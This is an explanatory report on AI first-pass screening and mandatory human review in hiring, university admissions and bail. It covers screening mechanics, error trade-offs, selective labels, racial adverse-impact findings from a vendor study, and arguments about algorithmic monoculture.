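# Human review after AI screening in hiring, college admissions and bail

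## What AI triage and human review mean in hiring, admissions and bail

AI triage, also called first-pass screening, is the use of software to score, rank or filter people before a human decides about them, or in place of a human decision. Employers use it on job applications, universities on parts of the admissions file, and American criminal courts on people awaiting trial. Some of the software uses machine learning, but much of it just applies a rule about qualifications or adds up points from a checklist. Human review means that a person with the authority to change the outcome examines the case, so a clerk who only forwards the software's rejection has not reviewed it.

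### One case from each field

Suppose an applicant left work for two years to look after a parent and now applies online for an office job. The employer's recruiting software rejects the application because it has a rule against gaps in full-time employment. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues found that most recruiting systems exclude candidates who miss certain criteria, such as continuous employment, whatever their other qualifications. Somebody at the company wrote the job description and switched on the filter, and a recruiter will read the applications that pass it, but nobody has to read the rejected application.

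The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) asks applicants for three essays, and software scores the writing from one to four. The score reflects features such as vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and length, and it appears on the screen of the admissions officer who reads the file, according to *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) in The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper. UNC has used the scoring since 2019, according to a contract described in the newspaper's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The university says that AI makes no admission decisions, and its guidelines advise officers to read the essays in full for a more accurate sense of the writing. In January 2023, the office had to move more than 1,300 applicants between its admit, waitlist and deny pools. Human readers made each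 change, and the office's presentations told them to pay attention to the essay scores when they reversed earlier decisions.

Bail is the decision whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial, and on what conditions. Many American judges now receive a pretrial risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. *AI in the court* (O'Brien and Kang, 2018) describes the first day Cleveland's municipal court used such scores, in August 2017. Hercules Shepherd, 18, had no criminal record, and police had found a small bag of cocaine on him at a traffic stop. The software gave him two out of six for the risk of another crime and one out of six for the risk of skipping court. Judge Jimmy Jackson Jr. read the scores, heard the public defender explain that more days in jail could get Shepherd expelled from school, and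 released him on a personal bond, which required no money up front. The defender thought the low score had helped.

### Who makes the decision

Jackson would have ruled on Shepherd's release with or without the software. The same is true of bail generally, so the dispute is about how the score affects the judge's decision. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022) requires court staff to run a risk assessment on every eligible defendant in temporary detention to support a recommendation, but a judge still rules. When Thurston County, in Washington State, introduced a risk score, it announced that judicial officers would continue to make all decisions about detention and release.

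In hiring, an employer can reject an applicant without anyone reading the application. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one vendor's screening software and judged that employers were likely to reject applicants without human consideration if the software did not recommend them. Admissions falls somewhere between hiring and bail. UNC promises that a human will read every application, but this is its own policy, and a spokesperson told The Daily Tar Heel that no law requires the university to read the essays.

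*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the economist Alex Albright's useful scale of how much an algorithm determines a decision. At one end, a human decides without an algorithm. Next, the human receives a prediction, and after that a prediction with a recommended action. At the far end, a rule dictates the outcome. Bail courts that use risk scores fall in the middle. A résumé filter is harder to place because it makes the decision for applicants who fail but only provides advice to a recruiter about those who pass.

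| | Hiring | Admissions | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | A filter, a ranking or a "recommend" label | An essay score or a summary of the file | A risk score, sometimes with a recommendation |
| Who decides | A recruiter or manager for those who pass; often the software for those who fail | Admissions staff, under the university's own policy | A judge |
| Can someone lose with no human reading the file? | Yes | Possible, though UNC rules it out | No |
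| What a wrong refusal costs the person | A chance at a job | A place at that university | Jail before any conviction, and often a job |

### How many applications arrive, and how much software screens

Employers say they screen applications because they cannot read them all. Most figures on application volume come from companies that sell recruiting software and count their own customers' applications. Greenhouse had about 254 applicants per advertised job in mid-2026, according to Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*. Employ, another vendor, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, HR Dive reported. ICIMS, a third, found only 31 applicants per open role, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*.

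Averages also hide how uneven the load is. Metaview, which sells software for high-volume recruiting and so has an interest in the matter, cites third-party data on 128 million applications to 784,361 jobs, with a mean of about 164 applications per job but a median of 11. One person could quickly read every application for the typical vacancy, so the case for automated screening rests on a minority of jobs that draw far more. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, mostly at large companies, drew an average of 2,404 applications each.

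Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45 percent in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) attributed part of the increase to AI tools. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Royle that job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to jobs in bulk. Employers respond by filtering more, and candidates who hear nothing send even more applications.

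Universities have a milder version of the problem. Common App, the shared application form that most selective American colleges accept, handled 10,786,782 first-year applications from about 1.5 million people in the 2025–26 season. *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026) reports that applications have grown 154 percent since 2016–17, partly because the number of member institutions rose from 701 to 1,146. Applications per institution grew roughly 55 percent, which still gives admissions offices much more to read. Bail caseloads depend on arrests, so inexpensive software cannot inflate them. New Jersey Courts counted 19,463 eligible defendants in the first half of 2025, or a little over 100 a day across the state.

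The share of employers that use AI to screen applicants is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts it at 90 percent in the United States, a figure that goes back to a 2020 survey by Fuller and colleagues. They asked executives in the United States, Britain and Germany about recruiting software that filters or ranks candidates. A plain keyword filter would count, so the survey did not measure the use of AI specifically. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, asked about AI directly in December 2025, and 27 percent of respondents reported its use in recruiting. Sixty percent of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100.

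The most relevant figure for human review is the share of employers that let software reject applicants without a person looking at their applications, and poll estimates of that share vary widely.

- In a Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, which Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment*, reported, 6 percent said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. A further 19 percent said it screened some people out under rules that humans had set. Together that is a quarter.
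- Resume.org surveyed 1,399 workers who knew their company's hiring practices. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* gives the results: 57 percent of companies used AI in hiring, and about three quarters of those let it reject candidates without human review. That makes about 42 percent of all the companies.
- MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* covers another 1,000 US hiring managers. In WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a summary of the same survey, 65 percent said AI rejected applicants before a human saw them.

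The sponsors of all three polls sell résumé help to job seekers, and each poll asked a different question. The practice is clearly common, but these polls are not enough to establish whether it is the norm.

Even less information is available on admissions. The Daily Tar Heel cites an estimate from the trade publication Inside Higher Ed that 17 percent of US universities use AI in admissions. In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it to*, Gecker (2025) reports that an official of the National Association for College Admission Counseling said the trend was too new to gauge. Many of the uses Gecker found are clerical, such as reading transcripts. However, Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, and Virginia Tech had made AI one of its two essay readers. Pretrial risk scores are in use in most US states.

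### Two kinds of error and two kinds of response

A wrongful rejection occurs when a screen turns away someone qualified, such as the applicant with the two-year gap, if she could have done the job. Of the employers that Fuller and colleagues surveyed, 88 percent agreed that their process removes qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they do not match the exact criteria in the job description. More recently, Axios (2026) reported that only 21 percent of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not removing qualified candidates. In bail, the counterpart is detaining someone who would have come back to court and committed no offence. Keith White, arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether detaining him was an error, because he never had the chance to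 show what he would have done if released. McKay points out that judges' mistakes come to light only when the judges are lenient.

A wrongful pass is the opposite error. In hiring, an applicant without the skills may get an interview by copying the right keywords into a résumé, but the interviewer can catch the mistake in an hour's conversation. In bail, a wrongful pass is the release of a defendant who then misses court or is arrested again, and someone may be harmed. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that about 8 percent of defendants whom its tool had not flagged for violence were later charged with a new violent offence, compared with just over 17 percent of those it had flagged. Most flagged defendants were therefore not charged with one either.

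An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Jackson would have overridden the software if he had looked at Shepherd's low scores and set a high money bail anyway. An override can correct an error or introduce one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, as when an admissions officer sees a low essay score, skims the essay and marks it down. Bernard Harcourt, a professor of law and political science at Columbia, warned O'Brien and Kang that such scores exert "a real gravitational pull on decision-makers". If scores influence reviewers strongly enough, requiring a human to approve the decision adds little.

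### Four things "mandatory human review" can mean

"Human review" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how much work they require and in whom they protect. The average position in Bommasani and colleagues' data drew 2,404 applications, and the software would recommend against about 1,000 of them. At two minutes a file, the average time a human reader at Virginia Tech spends on a single essay, reviewing those 1,000 would take about 33 hours.

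In **prior review of every case**, a person examines each file before any decision takes effect. Bail hearings and UNC admissions work this way. At UNC, trained evaluators assess every application and a member of the admissions committee decides, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application*. Reviewing every file for the average position in the hiring data would take 80 hours, which would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

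Under **prior review of rejections only**, the software may pass people on its own, but a person must confirm each refusal before it takes effect. In the Resume.org survey, 26 percent of the companies using AI required human oversight of every rejection. Review time falls to about 33 hours, all of it spent on people the software would reject. No one checks for wrongful passes at this stage. That is tolerable in hiring, where an interview usually follows, but it would be a strange rule for bail, where release may be the last decision before trial.

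**Review on request** means that a person looks again only if the rejected applicant asks. The cost depends on how many ask, and applicants can ask only if they know that software played a part and that they have a right to complain. Access to one's file is not a review. Two UNC students used federal privacy law to see their admissions records and found computer-generated essay scores. Both had already been admitted, and seeing the records did not give them a new decision.

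In a **sample audit**, someone checks a selection of decisions after they are made. An employer might review 50 of the 1,000 rejected files, chosen at random, in under two hours. If five of the 50 applicants are qualified, about 100 of the 1,000 were probably wrongly rejected, and the employer can fix the filter. The other 95 or so stay rejected unless the employer reopens their cases.

A legislature has to decide whether the law should require a person to review such decisions at all. If it should, the legislature also has to decide which of these arrangements would correct enough errors to justify its cost, and the choice may differ between hiring, admissions and bail.

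## How a first-pass screen sorts people and where its errors fall

The number of errors a reviewer could correct depends on how the screen works. Every screen takes in information about a person, turns it into a score or a label, and compares the result with a cut-off. A trained predictor bases its scoring rule on which features went together with an outcome, called the target, in past cases. A language model compares the file with written criteria, so it needs no past cases from the employer.

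### From the file to the recommendation

Pymetrics, the vendor in Bommasani and colleagues' data, sold trained predictors. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as "recommend". On average, 58.2 percent of a position's applicants got that label. Some employers saw a red, yellow or green flag instead, or one of five tiers. An employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which of its employees to use as examples.

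*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a bail score that a judge could work out by hand, used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The inputs include the defendant's age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and parole status. The developers kept the characteristics that had a statistically significant link to missing court or to a new arrest, and assigned points to each. The totals run from 0 to 73 for missing court and from 0 to 30 for a new arrest, and the software converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. A table then converts the two scores into a recommendation. One defendant with a 5 for missing court and a 4 for a new arrest was recommended for release with in-person reporting, while any defendant with a 6 for a new arrest is recommended for detention. The judge sees the scores, the recommendation and the facts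 behind them, along with information not used in the scores, such as a detailed description of the charges.

Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the manual for its recruiting software, gives a good example of screening with a language model. The recruiter writes up to 50 criteria for a job, and Ashby advises making each one something a résumé can prove. The model marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided, and gives its reasons. The recruiter then sees what percentage of the criteria each applicant meets, and can sort the list by that percentage or filter it and act on the whole filtered group at once. The recruiter doesn't have to choose a cut-off in advance, but working down the sorted list and stopping after 100 names has the same effect.

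A cut-off chosen for one language model's scores means little when applied to another's. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four freely downloadable models to give each of 210 synthetic résumés, covering 14 jobs, both a score out of 100 and a decision to shortlist or reject. The cut-off that best matched a model's own decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that switched models but kept its cut-off at 60 could therefore change who gets through without changing its criteria. Asking only for a pass or fail can hide differences in qualifications. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time.

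The layout of a résumé can also affect its score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without changing the facts, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Depending on the model, the rewrite changed the result of 28 to 46 percent of comparisons between two candidates. These were small models, and employers can now buy far better ones, so the rates may be much lower in current products.

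### What the target leaves out

A trained screen can predict its target well and still reject the wrong people if the target is a poor stand-in for what the employer, university or court wants to know.

Hiring screens are often trained to predict a past decision. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes one common kind that predicts whether a recruiter would have interviewed the applicant. Another predicts who gets hired, but counts everyone who was never interviewed as a failure. Both treat the recruiter's choice as proof of the applicant's quality, so if recruiters used to pass over graduates of unfamiliar colleges, the screen will do the same. The paper analysed 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company where copying the recruiters would have been a mistake. Among interviewed applicants, those whom recruiters were most inclined to pick were no more likely to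 be hired.

Universities tend to judge an admissions measure by how well it predicts students' average grades. But students choose their courses, and some are graded more harshly than others. *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity* draws on more than 5 million grades from 167,816 American students. SAT scores and high school grades explained 30 to 40 percent less of the variation in students' averages than in their individual course grades. A screen trained on averages will therefore tend to undervalue applicants heading for harshly graded subjects such as engineering.

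One alternative is to predict who will finish the degree, as Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues did with Danish data in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024). This target suits Danish universities, which receive between $21,000 and $46,000 for each student who graduates on time. But it counts a student who leaves early for a good job as a failure.

Bail scores usually predict a new arrest, because no court has a record of every crime. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) imagine two people with the same arrest record, one living in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Yet they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood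 as an input would make the score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the same distinction to COMPAS, an American risk tool, and concludes that it is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The size of this bias depends on the offence. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. Earlier research on violent crime suggested that police were at least as likely to arrest white offenders as Black ones. A score for violent rearrest may therefore be less distorted than a score for any rearrest.

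When a language model does the screening, written criteria replace the target. If a recruiter asks for five years of continuous employment, a model that applies the rule perfectly will still reject an applicant who spent two years looking after a parent.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer and 1,000 of them are qualified. The screen passes 80 percent of the qualified applicants and rejects 90 percent of the unqualified ones. This produces a shortlist of 1,700 people, 800 qualified and 900 unqualified. The screen rejects the other 8,300, of whom 200 are qualified.

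The screen classifies 8,900 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, or 89 percent. Rejecting everybody unread would be correct 90 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen when most applicants are unqualified. The screen stops nine in ten unqualified applicants, but there were nine times as many of them as qualified ones, so they still make up more than half of the shortlist. Mistakes are much rarer in the rejected pile, where about one applicant in 42 is qualified.

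The employer can move the cut-off. The table shows the same screen with a stricter and a more lenient cut-off, assuming the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cut-off | Qualified people passed | Unqualified people passed | Shortlist | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 270 | 870 | 400 |
| Original | 800 | 900 | 1,700 | 200 |
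| Lenient | 950 | 2,880 | 3,830 | 50 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the original one lets through 200 more qualified people and 630 more unqualified ones, or about three unqualified people for each qualified one. Moving from there to the lenient cut-off lets through another 150 qualified people, with about 13 unqualified people for each. The lenient cut-off makes sense for the employer only if missing one qualified applicant is worse for it than holding 13 wasted interviews. The employer needs a better score to reduce both kinds of error at once.

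Employers often set the cut-off by how many interviews they can hold. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95 percent of applicants at the résumé stage. At that rate, only 500 of the 10,000 would get through, and even a perfect screen would turn away half of the 1,000 qualified people. A reviewer who found these rejected applicants could not help them without more interview slots.

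### Why the 200 never appear in the employer's data

The employer learns from interviews that 47 percent of the 1,700 people on the shortlist were qualified. It cannot tell that the screen caught 80 percent of all qualified applicants, because it does not know how many of them the screen rejected. Its records would be the same if the screen had rejected 2,000 qualified people instead of 200.

The problem of selective labels is that outcomes exist only for the people whom somebody chose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A bail risk score has to predict what detained defendants would have done if released, but those outcomes are missing.

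Retraining the model can make the problem worse. If the vendor counts everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, the 200 become training examples of bad applicants. The next version will probably give similar people even lower scores, and the employer's figures won't show anything wrong.

Angelova and colleagues could tell little from the raw records about what share of judges made worse release decisions than the algorithm would have, because the records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. They first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have missed court or been rearrested. Between these two extremes, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

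### How researchers estimate the missing outcomes

The most common solution relies on differences between decision-makers. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out, one decision-maker might have approved a person whom another turned down. Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and seven of them miss court or get arrested. A lenient judge releases 90 of a similar 100, and 11 do. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to only four more failures, so the strict judge would have wrongly jailed about 16 of those 20 people. This assumes that the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did.

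Angelova and colleagues use a version that does not need this assumption. They measure how misconduct varies with judges' release rates, then extend the trend to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given risk score were released. The estimate is weakest beyond the release rate of the most lenient judge, where there are no data. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that never enter the record, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases its method can give only a range of possible answers.

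The same approach works in hiring. At the company Li and colleagues studied, applications went to human screeners at random, and a fairly lenient screener (at the 75th percentile) passed 50 percent more people than a fairly strict one (at the 25th). The applicants passed by strict screeners did no better at interview than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were turning away people as good as those they let through.

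Li and colleagues also estimated the missing outcomes from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. On this estimate, the company would have hired 32 percent of the people a trained model selected, compared with 10 percent of those its recruiters selected. The estimate is reliable only if the recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked, which is plausible because they worked from standardised online forms and never met the applicants. The result suggests that human first-pass screening can also miss many good applicants.

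Nielsen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only students who had already been admitted. Danish universities had to cut their intake by 10 percent, so the researchers asked which of these students each method would have turned away. Among students admitted on school grades, the tenth that the models ranked lowest had a completion rate at least 9.8 percentage points below that of the tenth with the lowest grades, so the models were better at finding likely dropouts. Data on admitted students can test a stricter cut-off, but they cannot show which of the refused applicants would have graduated.

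The most direct method is to let some people through at random. If the employer in the example interviewed 400 of its 8,300 rejected applicants, it would find about ten who were qualified. It could then estimate that between 100 and 380 of all the rejected applicants were qualified. Li and colleagues simulated a more targeted version, in which the model adds a bonus to the scores of applicants who differ from those it has data on. This lets the employer learn about kinds of people it would otherwise never interview, and in the simulation the estimated hiring rate was still 27 percent. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so bail research relies heavily on differences between judges.

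Researchers can also invent applicants so that they know the right answer in advance. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wrote pairs of résumés in which one candidate had every relevant qualification of the other plus one, two or three more. They asked nine language models to choose the better candidate, or to abstain if the two were equal. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 99 percent of the time. When they differed by one, it did so 87 to 93 percent of the time, and the weaker GPT-4o mini did so 50 to 59 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. But accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers switched to real people's résumés.

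For the typical model, 93 percent of the failures were abstentions and 7 percent were choices of the weaker candidate. An employer can send undecided files to a person, but nothing flags a confident wrong choice for review.

### Why interviews cannot bring back the 200

Even if the employer's interviewers never made a mistake, turning away all 900 unqualified people on the shortlist and keeping all 800 qualified ones, they would still miss the 200 qualified people the screen rejected. If they recognise only 90 percent of the qualified people they meet, 720 remain and the total loss rises to 280. Interviewers who see only the shortlist can remove people but not add any. The employer could truthfully say that a human approves every hire, although no human had looked at any of the 8,300 people the screen rejected. To find the 200, somebody has to open the rejected files, and how much work this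 takes depends on how the employer selects files for review.

Human assessment alongside the screen can find people the screen would miss. Danish universities rank all applicants by school grades, but applicants can also ask for a place through a second quota, where people assess their applications. Nielsen and colleagues report that students admitted this way had lower school grades than the others but higher graduation rates. These students chose this route themselves, so they may have been unusually motivated. Even so, reviewers who saw only the applicants with the best grades would have missed many of them.

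In bail, where a judge rules on every case, a screening error arrives as bad advice that the judge can still reject.

### What each error costs

Wrongly rejecting the 200 may do the employer almost no harm. If it has 20 vacancies, the other 800 qualified applicants are more than enough, so it has little reason of its own to search the rejected pile. In an even contest, each of the 1,000 qualified applicants would have had about a 2 percent chance of a job. The screen therefore deprives the 200 of about four jobs between them, which go to other applicants. Wrongly passing someone wastes an interview, which takes skilled staff away from other work.

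Losing a university place usually matters more than losing an interview, since most applicants get one chance a year, although many will have an offer elsewhere. A wrongful pass can also hurt the student, who may spend a year or two on a degree and leave without it. In Denmark, 25 to 30 percent of students drop out.

Bail differs from hiring in the share of people who would turn out well and in the harm an error can do. Only one applicant in ten was qualified in the hiring example, but most defendants would return to court without a new arrest. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about one in six released defendants missed court or was arrested again. Suppose that 8,000 out of 10,000 defendants would do fine, and apply the same error rates as before. The screen wrongly detains 1,600 people and wrongly releases 200. If each of the 1,600 spent 83 days in jail, as Keith White did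 in Kentucky, their time in jail would total more than 360 years. Some of the 200 might injure or kill someone, and there is no agreed way to weigh that against time in jail. The city's actual cut-offs were much more lenient than those in this example, and about 84 percent of defendants were recommended for release, usually with regular check-ins.

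## Racial disparities and repeated rejection in automated hiring

The 200 qualified applicants whom the screen rejected in the hiring example might come evenly from every racial group, or mostly from one. The next employer's screen might also reject the same people. Checking for a racial disparity requires data on many applicants, and checking for repeated rejection also requires data from several employers.

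Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor's models were not language models and did not read résumés. The data show whom the vendor recommended but not whom the employers hired. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could ask for confidential information to be removed, but it had no veto over the findings. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

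### A four-fifths calculation

American regulators look for adverse impact by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one, and a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule.

Suppose an employer uses one vendor's software to screen applicants for two jobs, analyst and customer service. The software recommends 60 percent of white applicants for each job. It recommends 40 percent of Black applicants for the analyst job and 60 percent for the customer service job.

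| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Customer service | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 480 of 800 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

The analyst job clearly fails the rule, since 40 divided by 60 is 0.67. The combined figures pass it comfortably because three quarters of the Black applicants applied for the job where the software treated both groups alike, and their results outweigh those of the other 100.

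A low ratio can also arise by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues added a test of statistical significance. The test divides the gap between the two rates by the random variation expected with that many applicants, and the gap counts as significant if the result is at least 1.96. The analyst job scores 3.6. With the same rates but a tenth as many applicants, it would score 1.1, which is too low to rule out chance. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also made the test stricter to allow for the false positives that come from checking hundreds of positions at once.

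Failing the rule can lead to an investigation, but it does not make an employer's conduct illegal. The employer may be able to show that the screen serves a business need and that no less discriminatory method would serve it as well.

### What the 25.87 percent means

Pymetrics had published audits that pooled all its positions and found no disparity large enough to attract scrutiny. The pooled figures in the new data are consistent with those audits. The software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black applicants' rate to the white applicants' rate is 0.90.

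The results look different when each position is analyzed separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62 percent) had an adverse impact on them. The same was true of 47 of 883 positions (5.32 percent) for Asian applicants and four of 877 for white applicants. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

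Bommasani and colleagues argue that the position is the right unit because American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its totals for men and women might still match. The argument is convincing, and it also counts against the official guidance for New York City's hiring law, whose sample calculation appears to merge data from different employers. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be "an example of best practice". The company tried to remove bias from every model before using it, but this wasn't enough, possibly because a job's applicants differed from the people on whom the company had tested the model.

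In the study's best-known finding, 25.87 percent of applications from Black applicants, or 39,986 applications, went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 14.74 percent, or 115,317 applications. These are shares of applications, not people, although the headline of Lichtenberg's article refers to "over 25% of Black applicants". Among Black applicants, 30.70 percent applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on Black applicants.

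The software recommended many of the 39,986 applications, so the shortfall in recommendations is a better measure of the harm. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have got a recommendation, or about 7 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall is 29,320, or about 4 percent.

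The affected positions tended to be large, partly because a gap is easier to confirm when many people apply. Small positions may have similar gaps that no test can detect. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers think their totals are too low.

None of this shows that human screening would have been fairer. In an earlier experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, only some of which used software to screen. Bommasani and colleagues cite the experiment's finding that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. The two percentages measure different things, so we cannot use them to judge whether software or people screen more fairly.

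### Rejected by every employer

The same data show how often one person failed every screen. Most people applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, about 10 percent (roughly 3,600 people) got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4 percent (about 21 people) got none. The paper's abstract and most of the coverage give the figure for ten positions, but the figure for four is much firmer evidence because it covers far more people.

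Some applicants would be rejected every time by chance alone. On average, 41.8 percent of a position's applicants were rejected. If four such decisions were independent, about 3 percent of applicants would be rejected all four times. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than chance predicted.

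The likely cause is shared inputs. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Forty-two models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers using the same model would get the same score from both. Few applicants were in that situation, and more often different models gave similar weight to the same game results.

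In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, by contrast, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the higher-than-chance number in their own data may be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues wrote their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

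The researchers found that no one was rejected by every model. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, with usable results for 939 people, and even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. Because people apply for only some jobs, the researchers also simulated applications to jobs that each person might plausibly have considered. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

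### Does a shared algorithm shut more people out?

Bommasani and colleagues call this algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the paper, has argued against it for several years. Someone rejected by one employer can normally try another, whose recruiters may see the application differently. Applicants lose that second chance if both employers use the same algorithm.

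Sharing a screen can greatly increase the number of applicants whom every employer rejects. If 1,000 people all apply to three employers that each screen out 40 percent, 64 fail all three screens when the screens are independent, and 400 do when the employers share one. Creel also makes the moral argument that those 400 could reasonably object to the shared screen if an easy alternative, such as some randomness in each employer's screening, would spread the chances more widely.

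Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the argument relies on the wrong count. If each of the three employers has ten vacancies, 30 people get jobs and 970 do not, whichever screens the employers use. An applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another, because the first employer's top choices are no longer available.

Their smallest example has three candidates and two firms, which take turns hiring one person each. If the firms share a ranking, candidate C goes without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, C goes without a job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the risk is one third either way. Separate algorithms can also leave out someone whom every firm ranks second, if each firm has a different first choice.

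Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would leave more people jobless if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. But firms would then have to create extra jobs when they used separate algorithms, and there is no reason to expect that. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past the screen is worth much to someone who isn't hired.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing one algorithm among employers may either raise or lower the risk of shutting out a whole racial group. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, though not always the same one, sharing an algorithm would exclude its lowest-ranked group completely. Using different algorithms would probably let in some people from each group. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a combination of different ones still could by chance. They add that bias is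 easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to examine.

They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information, since several independent assessments of a candidate contain more evidence than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm. Averaging all the separate scores into a single shared score worked best, though it may not be practical. A shared algorithm can also keep overlooking good people, because no firm hires them and learns that they were good.

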